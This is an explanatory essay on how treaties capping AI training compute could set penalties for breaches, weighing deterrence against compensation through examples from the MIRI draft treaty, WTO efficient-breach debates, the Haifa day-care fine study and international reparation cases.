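# Setting penalties for breaches of international agreements on AI development

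## What a breach would be and what a penalty is for

An international agreement on AI development is a treaty, so far hypothetical, in which states promise to limit how they and the companies on their territory build AI systems. A common proposal is to cap the computing power used to train any one model. Such a treaty would need a response to breaches, which usually includes a penalty. A penalty is any loss the agreement imposes for a breach, whether of money, trade or access to the chips that AI runs on. Its size should depend on its purpose. Compensating others for the damage a breach did can require a very different amount from deterring breaches, which means making a party expect to lose more than it gains by breaking the rule.

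### Training runs and why proposals cap them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and a big model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, chips adjust the parameters repeatedly until the model performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

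*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task). Under the draft, states would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, including the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, because the parameters of many of them are public and governments cannot recall them.

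The draft measures hardware in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in roughly two years, while a thousand would reach 10^24 in twelve days. Real runs are slower. The 10^24 cap is low by industry standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would forbid training runs of a size that a company has already completed.

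Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit the number of computing operations used in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand. Large training runs also require thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and which inspectors can look for. An arms control precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves the parties less room to dispute the treaty's wording, though they may still disagree about measurement.

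The cap's weakness is that the level of capability it permits rises over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a training run at the cap two years into the agreement would produce a model that would have taken nine times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training and lets the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds. For the same reason, the number of FLOP by which a run exceeds the cap is a poor guide to how serious the breach is. A run at twice the cap would be more serious in the agreement's fifth year than in its first.

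### From a late report to a secret run

Parties to the MIRI draft would take on many duties, and breaking them would not be equally serious. Four kinds of breach, from minor to grave, give the range:

- **A late report.** Each party updates its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips. A missed date may be nothing worse than bad administration.
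- **A refused inspection.** Large clusters have to stand in declared facilities that inspectors can visit, and a party can also seek a "challenge inspection" where it suspects another of cheating. A refusal injures nobody directly, but it leaves the other parties blind.
- **An undeclared chip cluster.** The line is at computing capacity above that of 16 H100s. Whoever hides a large enough cluster has the means to train in secret, whether or not the training has begun.
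- **A secret run above the cap.** The other duties exist mainly to prevent this one.

An unapproved run between the two thresholds would fall somewhere between the hidden cluster and the secret run.

Other governments will rarely see a secret training run directly. They'll see a gap in a register or a refused inspection. If the penalty for refusing an inspection is small and the penalty for a proven run above the cap is large, a party with a secret run to hide will refuse the inspectors and accept the smaller penalty. The penalty for obstruction therefore has to reflect what the obstruction may conceal, since obstruction by itself does almost no harm.

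Under Article II of the draft treaty, the parties presume that unauthorised development above the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove intent. But the presumption applies only once someone has shown that the development took place, and it doesn't cover a refused inspection.

### When a company breaks the cap

Only states would be parties to such a treaty, but companies do much of the training at the frontier. Article IV of the MIRI draft therefore requires each party not to conduct training runs above the cap and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. A state has clearly broken the treaty if a government laboratory trains a forbidden model, but if a private company does it, whether the state has broken the treaty depends on what "permit" means.

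A government that knew about a forbidden run and did nothing has permitted it on any reading. It is less clear whether a government that didn't know is in breach. Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" such development, which suggests that a state that fails to prevent a run has breached its duty, however hard it tried. The wording of Article IV is more lenient. On either reading, a government that discovers a forbidden run has to report it and stop it, and failing to report it is a separate breach.

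The size of the penalty depends on whether a state ran the project itself or carelessly let a company do it. A state that ran the project hoped for a large gain, perhaps a military or economic lead, and a penalty has to outweigh that gain to deter it. A careless state saved only the cost of policing its companies, which is far less, so a smaller penalty would be enough to make it careful. But a lower penalty for carelessness invites governments to let a company do the work and then deny knowing about it. Drafters who want the lower penalty therefore have to make the government show that it was actually supervising its companies.

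### Two aims, two amounts

Suppose a breach brings the violator a gain of 10 and does the other parties a harm of 4, in any unit you like. Suppose also that the others discover half of all such breaches and can prove who was responsible, so the detection probability is one-half.

A compensatory penalty equals the harm, which here is 4. When the others collect it, they are as well off as they were before the breach. But the violator gains 10 and pays 4 in only half of the cases, or 2 on average. Its expected profit is therefore 8, which gives it an incentive to breach the agreement again.

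A deterrent penalty has to turn that profit into a loss. The violator pays only half the time, so the penalty must exceed 20 for its average payment to exceed its gain of 10. With a penalty of 24, it pays 12 on average and expects to lose 2 by breaching. In this example, the penalty needed to deter the breach is more than five times the penalty needed to compensate for it, because of both the size of the gain and the breaches that nobody catches.

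The example is simplified in several ways. The victims recover their 4 only when they catch the violator, so over many breaches they still bear half the harm. The violator is assumed to pay in full and to care only about its average outcome. It also keeps its 10 even when caught. This is fairly realistic for AI, because a trained model is a file and the violator could keep a copy after paying any fine. If the others could stop the training run before it finished, a smaller penalty would be enough.

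Compensation can also require a larger penalty than deterrence does. If the harm were 400 instead of 4, the compensatory penalty would be 400, twenty times the amount at which a breach stops being worthwhile, and the violator might be unable to pay it. Scher and colleagues are considering harms of this kind, up to human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

If a treaty set no penalty for exceeding a training cap, states would need another reason to comply. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap signed by the NATO countries and China, and assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council might follow a violation, but Finke expects only minor material factors to bind the great powers and takes the damage to a violator's reputation as the main reason to comply. That damage would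 be real, but nobody has set its size. Finke notes that the value of a good reputation depends on continued gains from trade between states with and without advanced AI, which are uncertain. If Finke is right, a penalty would have to supply most of the missing deterrence.

### Where negotiations stand in December 2026

No international agreement limiting frontier training is in force. A limit would have little effect without the United States and China, which have agreed to talk.

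At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. The statements use different names for the technology, but each describes the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with a further exchange due by the end of November. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought these results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

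The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military decisions. That understanding covers the use of AI in war but not the training of AI. Without a text, the two sides would have trouble saying what counts as a breach, let alone what the penalty should be.

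Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Those restrictions harm China, but they aren't a penalty in the sense used here, because they weren't imposed in response to a breach of any agreed limit on training.

Wider forums have produced no limit on training either. UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but without the binding rules that many countries wanted. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains that any one state can block a decision there. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to adopt a compact on AI at its Manchester summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham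 Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists his four proposed safeguards, which do not include a training cap: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs American and Chinese support.

The closest thing to a signed commitment is a domestic US document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on 29 September. It is a single page on internal controls and audits, and it carries no legal penalty. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and that the word "will" appears only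 where they promise to meet regularly. He argues that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from an enforceable agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had breached terms worded that way.

Companies have also slowed down on their own. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It can end the delay at any time without breaching any obligation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only law can secure wide compliance.

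A dispute about whether anyone could police a treaty underlies the lack of one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September that it would be impossible to verify whether China kept any promise on AI (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training takes thousands of chips that inspectors can trace. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. The harder a breach is to prove, the larger the penalty must be. To deter a breach that gains 10, the penalty must be just over 20 if the other parties can prove one breach in two, and just over 1,000 if they can prove one in a hundred.

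## Choosing the aim: putting a price on breach or preventing it

Before drafters set the size of a penalty, they have to decide whether a party may breach the agreement if it is willing to pay. If so, the penalty is a kind of price and should equal the harm the breach causes. If the aim is to prevent the breach, the penalty has to be so large that no party would choose to pay it. Drafters can decide this separately for each duty in the treaty.

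### Prices, sanctions and who has to consent

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguishes two reasons the law makes people pay. A price is what you pay to do something the law allows, such as parking in a paid space. A sanction is a penalty for doing something the law forbids, such as parking across a fire station's exit. (Here the word covers any such penalty, not only economic sanctions between states.) Both drivers might lose the same amount of money, but only the second has done something wrong.

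A sanction, unlike a price, also makes the cost jump at the line between allowed and forbidden conduct, according to Living Economics's summary of Cooter's article. Most people obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable sanction, so drawing the line well may matter more than getting the amount exactly right. But some people treat a sanction as a price. They multiply it by the chance of getting caught and break the rule whenever they expect to gain more than that. A government deciding whether to train a forbidden model may well do this, since the stakes are high and it has the staff to make the calculation.

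Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, look at the same choice from the viewpoint of the person who holds a legal right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without asking if they pay a value set by an outside body. If the right is inalienable, even a willing holder cannot sell it. One house can have all three kinds of protection. A neighbour has to make an offer the owner accepts, the government can take the house for a public project if it pays compensation, and a sale by a drunk owner is invalid.

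Under a training cap, each party has a right to have the others stay within the cap. Under a liability rule, China could exceed the cap and pay the United States whatever damages an arbitrator assessed. Under a property rule, China would need American consent before a training run above the cap, and going ahead without consent would bring a penalty that no government would choose to accept. If the right were inalienable, the run would be unlawful even if both governments agreed to it.

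### The case for letting a party pay and proceed

Some breaches of contract do more good than harm, and many law and economics scholars think the law should allow these "efficient breaches." *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System* (Schwartz and Sykes, 2002) applies the idea to trade agreements, and *Efficient Breach of International Law* (Posner and Sykes, 2011) extends it to treaties in general. Both start from the premise that negotiators cannot foresee every change in circumstances, so keeping a promise may end up harming one party more than it benefits the others.

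Suppose for now that everyone sees the breach in the earlier example, where the gain is 10 and the harm is 4. If the violator pays the others 4, they are as well off as if it had complied, and it keeps 6. A penalty of 24 would have prevented the breach and lost that net gain of 6. If the gain were only 3, paying 4 would leave the violator 1 worse off, so it would comply. A payment equal to the harm therefore gives a party reason to breach only when it gains more than the others lose, and nobody else has to know how large its gain is.

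If the other parties catch only half of all breaches, Posner and Sykes would double the payment to 8, so that the violator still pays 4 on average. The violator would go ahead with the breach and expect to keep 6.

Requiring consent could lead to the same breach, because the violator could buy the others' agreement. The violator would offer up to 10, the others would accept anything above 4, and a deal at 7 would leave each side 3 better off. Schwartz and Sykes reject a consent requirement for the WTO because it had 144 members when they wrote. A government that wanted to withdraw a trade concession might need the agreement of dozens of others, and each could hold out for a larger share. Ten states that each lose 0.4 might each demand 2, for a total of 20. The deal would then fail because the violator would offer at most 10, although everyone could have gained from it.

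That objection is weaker for AI. Posner and Sykes accept that renegotiation is most realistic in treaties between two states on a narrow subject, and a training cap that depends mainly on the United States and China would be fairly close to that. If each can ask the other for an exception, there is less need to let either exceed the cap and pay afterwards.

Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef is the standard example of a breach that may have been worth allowing. WTO adjudicators found the ban unlawful. Because Europe has kept the ban for so long despite retaliation, Posner and Sykes think European officials may well have gained more from it than officials abroad lost. By 2011 the parties were reportedly close to a settlement in which Europe would keep the ban and let in more hormone-free beef from the United States and Canada.

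In this argument, Schwartz and Sykes measure a government's gains and losses by the political support its officials enjoy, since officials negotiate the treaties. That measure may be good enough for a trade dispute over beef. But a dangerous training run would also threaten people whose support none of those officials needs, including people in states outside the treaty, and the governments could be satisfied with a payment that did nothing for them.

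### Whether a party can buy its way out of a treaty duty

Trade lawyers have argued since the 1990s about whether WTO members may continue a breach if they offer compensation or accept retaliation. A member that loses a case has a reasonable time to change its law. If it doesn't, it can agree compensation with the winner, or the winner can withdraw trade concessions worth as much as the continuing harm. Bello (1996), in *WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding: Less is More*, points out that the organisation "has no jailhouse" and relies on voluntary compliance. She considers the flexibility this gives governments the system's great strength. On that view, a government that cannot politically give up a measure may keep it and accept the consequences.

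Jackson (1997), in *WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding: Misunderstandings on the Nature of Legal Obligation*, argued the opposite, that a losing member has to comply. He cited eleven provisions. Under the strongest, compensation and retaliation are temporary, full compliance is preferred to both, and a case stays under review until the member complies. Schwartz and Sykes answer that "preferred" doesn't mean "mandatory", and that members may keep a case under review just to adjust the amount. They also argue that members who wanted compliance in every case would have agreed on a penalty large enough to secure it. Jackson (2004), in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports*, called their approach "markedly deficient".

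Jackson has the better reading of the text, because a permanent option to pay is hard to reconcile with measures the drafters called temporary. But Schwartz and Sykes better describe the practical result, since a member that can tolerate the retaliation can continue its breach indefinitely. WTO arbitrators have held that retaliation should induce compliance but may not exceed the harm. *World Trade Organization Remedies and the Assessment of Proportionality* concludes that neither compliance nor efficient breach explains the system well, and that the real value of arbitrators' review is to stop retaliation from escalating.

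Posner and Sykes think nothing of substance depends on whether we call a paid-for breach a violation. Under a training cap, however, the answer would affect what the other parties could demand. If payment discharged the duty, they would have to stop objecting once they had the money, but if the duty survived payment, they could still demand that the violator stop the training run and give up the model. Under general international law the duty survives, since a state that makes reparation (what it owes for the injury it caused) is not released from the duty it broke. Drafters could avoid the dispute by stating, for each duty, whether payment discharges it.

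### What happened when day-care centres fined late parents

A small penalty can also make breaches more common. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents often came late, so a teacher had to stay behind, and their contract with the centre set no consequence for this. The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four made no change. The fine was low, as a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking ticket cost 75. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the count continued for another four weeks.

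At the centres with the fine, late pick-ups doubled from an average of 8 a week per centre beforehand to 16 while the fine applied, then rose to 19 after it ended. At the other centres, the averages for the same periods were 10, 9 and 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine changed what parents believed would happen if they were late. At first, parents did not know what a centre might do if they were late too often, such as exclude their child. When the fine appeared, they concluded that nothing worse would happen to them, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. Many later writers have preferred a moral explanation, in which parents felt they were imposing on the teacher before the fine and felt they were buying a service once it was introduced.

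Later evidence shows that fines don't always have this effect. From January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fined parents who were late to collect children from its 32 leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had planned the fine with parents and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that a fine was the worst they faced. But Deschamps and Pénin compared one year with the next, and the town introduced all these features together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

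Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, asked people in an online survey how they would behave in the Haifa situation. The initial results were the reverse of the original study's. People expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not change. People's predictions about themselves are weaker evidence than real parents' behavior, but the result is a reason not to treat the Haifa effect as a general law.

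How much of the Haifa result applies to states depends on the explanation for it. Guilt towards a tired teacher has no close counterpart between rival governments. The information explanation applies better. Under a cap with no listed penalty, a government considering a breach has to guess whether its rivals would respond with a chip embargo, trade sanctions or a forbidden training run of their own. If the treaty lists a modest fine, the government may take that as the limit of what it faces. It could also claim that paying the fine settled the matter, which would reduce the reputational damage that Finke expects to provide most of the deterrence. But governments study their rivals far more closely than parents study a day-care centre, so they may learn less from a listed fine. The Haifa parents were also certain to be caught, and their breach was minor. The experiment gives drafters a good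 reason to state that a listed penalty is a minimum and that the duty continues after payment, though it does not establish that a small fine for exceeding a training cap would backfire.

### When a price is the right tool

The efficient-breach argument works only if the payment allows breaches that do more good than harm and deters the rest. This requires four conditions to hold.

Putting a price on breach works only if someone can measure the harm. Suppose a violator would gain 10 from a breach that does 40 in harm. If arbitrators assess the harm at 4, the violator pays 4 and goes ahead, and the parties together end up 30 worse off. Drafters who know which conduct is dangerous but can't say how much harm it does are better off prohibiting it than pricing it.

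The payment also has to reach the victims and cover their losses. Otherwise the violator may pay the right amount while the people it harmed stay worse off, and the claim that nobody loses is false.

Putting a price on breach works only if the violator can pay and somebody can collect. A party that owns 50 and risks doing harm of 400 has no financial reason to care about the last 350. Collection is a problem even in trade, where states built an elaborate system for it. *A Framework for WTO Reform* (Pauwelyn, 2026) describes WTO dispute settlement as voluntary now that appointments to its Appellate Body are blocked.

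Finally, some breaches have to be worth allowing. If every breach of a duty harms others more than it benefits the violator, there is no reason to offer the option of breaching. Supporters of efficient breach accept this. Schwartz and Sykes say a property rule is likely to be better where departing from a duty is always inefficient. Posner and Sykes would let victims retaliate as heavily as they choose when everyone can readily see that a breach does more harm than good, though they note that a ceiling may still make sense if retaliation is expensive.

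### A late report, a small excess and a catastrophic run

Suppose a ministry sends in its register of large chip clusters ten days late. The harm is mostly extra work for the inspectors, who can add up their hours. The ministry can pay that sum into the inspectorate's budget, and almost any state can afford it. Some delays are also worth allowing, because a government dealing with a flood does better to file an accurate register late than to guess on time. A late report therefore meets all four conditions. For the most trivial lapses, even charging a fee is too much trouble. Posner and Sykes imagine a town in Tonga that rewrites its building code after a fire and neglects some WTO procedures, without any foreign exporter noticing.

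It is harder to decide whether to price or prevent a run slightly above the cap. Suppose a company declares its run, means to stop at the cap of 10^24 FLOP and finishes at 1.1 × 10^24. A thousand H100s at full speed could do the extra computing in a little over a day. It probably adds little capability, but nobody can be sure of that in advance. Much of the harm would come from how the other parties reacted if they decided the cap was no longer firm, and that harm is difficult to value. They could at least receive a payment, which a large AI company could afford.

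I doubt that such runs are worth allowing in exchange for a fee. A company with a good reason to exceed the cap can ask for permission first. Inspectors would already be approving many smaller runs, so one more request would add little work. If a fee were always available, companies would plan for 1.1 × 10^24 from the start, which would in effect raise the treaty's cap. I expect the same pressure would then build at the new level.

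The better rule is to keep the prohibition and treat honest accidents mildly. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so if a company exceeded the cap by accident, inspectors could make it go back to the last copy saved before that point and pay for the inspection. A company that hid the excess should not be treated this mildly.

A run that risks catastrophe fails every condition. Suppose the gain from the run is 10 and the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000,000. The expected harm is 1,000 if the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, but only 1 if the chance is one in a million, in which case the run would be justified under the efficient-breach argument. An arbitrator would have no record of past catastrophes from which to determine the right figure. No violator could pay for an actual catastrophe afterwards. It could pay for the risk beforehand, but that money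 would have to reach everyone who bore the risk, including people whose governments never joined the treaty.

Someone who thinks the danger is remote and the medical benefits are large may believe some of these runs are worth allowing. That would be a reason to raise the cap or openly grant an exception, but not to let one government decide alone and pay later. Even requiring consent may be too weak a safeguard, because the United States and China could approve each other's dangerous runs while the rest of the world shared the risk. Drafters therefore have a case for making this prohibition inalienable.

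A treaty can therefore charge for late reports and prohibit catastrophic runs. But a party could use the minor breach to hide the serious one, as it could with a refused inspection. A large cluster can reach the cap within two weeks, so a government that could pay a daily fee for a missing register might finish a forbidden run before anyone looked. The fee should cover only a few days, and only while the government lets inspectors in on request. After that, the other parties should treat the missing register as obstruction and penalise it.

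## Measuring harm for a compensatory penalty

If a treaty sets a compensatory penalty for a breach, someone has to work out how much the breach harmed the other parties. International courts and claims bodies have long done this for seized property, accidents and wars. Their method gives a reliable figure for a sunken ship and a rough one for a war, but it would leave out most of the risk from a dangerous training run.

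### What a state owes for the injury it causes

In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled on Poland's 1922 takeover of a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia. It held that a state in the wrong must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". A tribunal therefore compares the injured state's position with the one it would probably have been in without the breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included this duty of full reparation in Article 31 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reproduces the articles with commentary. Courts treat the articles' rules on compensation as customary law, which binds states generally, even though the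 articles are not a treaty.

Article 34 lists three forms of reparation, which a tribunal can combine:

- **Restitution** (Article 35) restores the earlier situation, for example by returning a ship. A state need not attempt it if it is impossible or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit.
- **Compensation** (Article 36) covers the remaining damage that has a money value, including lost profits if the claimant can establish them.
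- **Satisfaction** (Article 37) deals with injuries that have no money value, such as an insult to a state's sovereignty. It often takes the form of an apology or an admission of the breach.

For a forbidden training run, restitution could mean deleting the model. But if someone has copied the parameters, deletion won't restore the earlier situation, and the injured states will have to rely mainly on compensation.

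Compensation is easiest to calculate when what was lost has a price. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Law Commission (2001) describes how the International Court of Justice calculated what Albania owed: £700,087 to replace one ship, about £94,000 for damage to the other, and £50,048 for pensions, medical treatment and similar costs.

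The claimant must also show that the breach caused the loss. The International Court requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link, which excludes remote consequences. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, cites the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change, in which the judges accepted that this standard may vary with the rule broken and the kind of damage. A tribunal may also ask whether the rule was meant to prevent that kind of loss.

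A violator may owe the full amount even if someone else contributed to the damage. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania had not laid the mines that damaged British warships, but it had failed to warn the ships, and Britain recovered its whole claim. Victims cannot recover losses they could reasonably have avoided.

Compensation stops at the loss. Even satisfaction may not be punitive under the Commission's articles, and Paparinskis, in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, treats punitive damages as impermissible. What the violator gained makes no difference to the amount. (Countermeasures are a separate way to press a state to comply, with their own limit of proportionality.)

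### What claimants asked for and what they received

In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up but claimed just over C$6 million, because it left out costs it would have borne anyway. The International Law Commission records that Canada included only costs that were reasonable, proximately caused by the crash and possible to calculate with reasonable certainty. The claim did not cover the risk of the debris hitting a town. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

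A much larger programme followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss, and the United Nations Compensation Commission received about 2.7 million claims for about $352.5 billion. It awarded about $52.4 billion, or 15% of the amount claimed. The money came from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, and the last payment went out in January 2022.

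To deal with so many people, the Compensation Commission offered some claimants fixed sums on a lower standard of proof. The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022) gives the amounts as $2,500 for someone who was seriously injured or had lost a spouse, child or parent, and up to $10,000 for a family. People who could document larger losses could claim up to $100,000 through another procedure. An AI treaty could also use fixed sums if a forbidden model did a small amount of damage to each of millions of people.

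The International Court had far less evidence when it assessed what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the war of 1998 to 2003. The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages* (2022) reports that Congo sought $11 billion. Congo alleged 180,000 civilian deaths, but the judges found too little evidence for that number, and the other estimates were also weak. A UN report estimated more than 60,000 deaths in the Ituri region alone but did not show how it reached the figure. By Uganda's count, another UN report included 2,291 deaths that might reasonably be traced to Uganda. A database of armed conflicts attributed only 32 deaths to clashes involving Ugandan forces.

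A court-appointed expert used the same database to estimate 14,663 direct civilian deaths across the country, including 5,769 in Ituri. Uganda had occupied Ituri and had a duty to protect people there, so the judges held it responsible for the deaths in that region, which the database had probably undercounted. They could not blame Uganda for all 8,894 deaths elsewhere, because many other forces were fighting. They settled on a range of 10,000 to 15,000 deaths, but said the evidence could not establish even an approximate number.

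In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the International Court of Justice awarded a single "global sum" of $225 million for all harm to people, including injuries, without setting a price per death. Even if the whole sum had been for deaths, it would have come to between $15,000 and $22,500 for each. The court awarded a further $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for damage to natural resources. The total was $325 million, about 3% of the claim, payable in five yearly instalments of $65 million, with 6% interest on late payments.

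The judges accepted weaker evidence than usual because Uganda had controlled the territory where much of the proof was. But they rejected a claim for 2,000 dead Congolese soldiers, since a state should have records of its own forces. A tribunal might similarly let states injured by a secret training run rely on inference about events inside the violator's data centre, but would expect them to document their own losses.

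### Applying the method to a forbidden training run

Suppose a government secretly trains a model far above the cap. Thieves steal a copy and use it to attack hospitals in another country, and inspectors discover the training run soon afterwards. The amounts below are invented to illustrate which parts of the harm a tribunal could be expected to compensate.

**Harm that has happened.** The attack costs the hospitals and their patients $200 million. The victims' government has to show that the attackers used this model and could not have done the same damage with a lawful one. If they could have done half the damage with a lawful model, the training run caused only the other half. The theft of the model need not excuse the violator, just as Albania was held responsible even though the minelayer was unknown. But a hospital that had ignored an urgent security update might lose part of its claim.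 In this example, the government proves the full $200 million.

**Cost of the response.** Governments spend $50 million on tracing copies of the model, repairing computer systems and carrying out emergency inspections. Of this, $20 million is salaries for officials already on the payroll, which may not be recoverable. When Guinea unlawfully seized the tanker *Saiga*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to award compensation for the time officials of the ship's flag state had spent on the case, because this was part of their normal work. A cautious estimate of the award is therefore $30 million. Drafters who want violators to pay for inspectors' time should say so in the treaty.

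**Strategic disadvantage to rivals.** Other governments now face a state with a more capable model, and they spend $2 billion on extra defences. This may be the largest loss so far, but also the hardest to recover. The violator can argue that those governments chose to spend the money and would have needed better defences anyway. The International Court of Justice has not decided whether general damage to a country's economy is compensable, even after an unlawful war. Trade arbitrators can estimate lost exports from past sales, but there is no similar record for estimating the value of a lead in AI.

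If the cap exists only to prevent a catastrophe, a tribunal may decide that it doesn't protect a rival company's sales or a rival army's advantage. If the parties also want to preserve a balance between them, they should write that into the agreement. In this example, we assume that the tribunal awards nothing under this heading.

The breach also adds a risk that the model will later escape control or help someone make a biological weapon. Article 36 covers damage that a breach has caused, so a tribunal would probably award nothing for a disaster that has not happened. The total award would then be $230 million, however dangerous the model is.

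### How a small probability changes the total

An economist would count the risk as a loss already imposed on everyone exposed to it. The usual way to value it is to multiply the added chance of a catastrophe by the loss it would cause. The harm from the run is then:

H = damage done + response cost + strategic loss + (added chance of catastrophe × size of the loss)

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The first three items come to $2.25 billion, counting the officials' time and the extra defences in full.

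| Added chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Total harm (H) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.1 billion | $2.35 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $12.25 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $102.25 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1,000 billion | $1,002.25 billion |

The risk adds little to the total in the first row but makes up nearly all of it in the last. If the probability were wrong by a factor of ten, years of work on the hospitals' bills would not make the final figure much more accurate.

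Averaging experts' estimates doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose nine experts in ten put the chance at one in a million and the tenth puts it at one in a thousand. The average is about one in 10,000, which gives an expected loss of about $10 billion. That is a hundred times what the majority would calculate, and almost all of it comes from one person's estimate, so the choice of experts could determine the penalty.

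The harm should be measured using only the increase in the probability of catastrophe that the breach caused. If lawful AI development already carried a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and a secret training run raised it to 1.1 in 1,000, the violator added one in 10,000. The violator would argue that the earlier risk was high and its own contribution small, and nobody can observe either number.

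### When compensation cannot work

Most forbidden runs that inspectors discover early will have injured nobody yet, but they are still breaches. The United Nations commentary gives fishing in a closed season as an example of a breach whose damage may be distant or uncertain, and explains that states can still promise unconditionally not to do it. The violator has to stop, but it may owe the other states no more than satisfaction.

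In 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland. France later agreed with New Zealand to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but let them leave early. In 1990, arbitrators found that this breach had offended New Zealand's dignity, but they awarded no compensation. They declared that France had acted wrongfully and recommended that it pay $2 million into a fund for friendly relations. A comparable outcome would do little to deter a government that hoped for a lasting military lead.

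At the other extreme, the harm may be too large for anyone to pay for. No government could raise $100 trillion. In the Congo case, the Court left open whether judges should reduce an award because of the burden on the paying state. Paparinskis, who now leads the Commission's work on compensation, has proposed a safeguard against crippling awards, and Oyarzábal supports it. This would protect the violator's population, but compensation would cover a smaller share of the harm as the harm grew.

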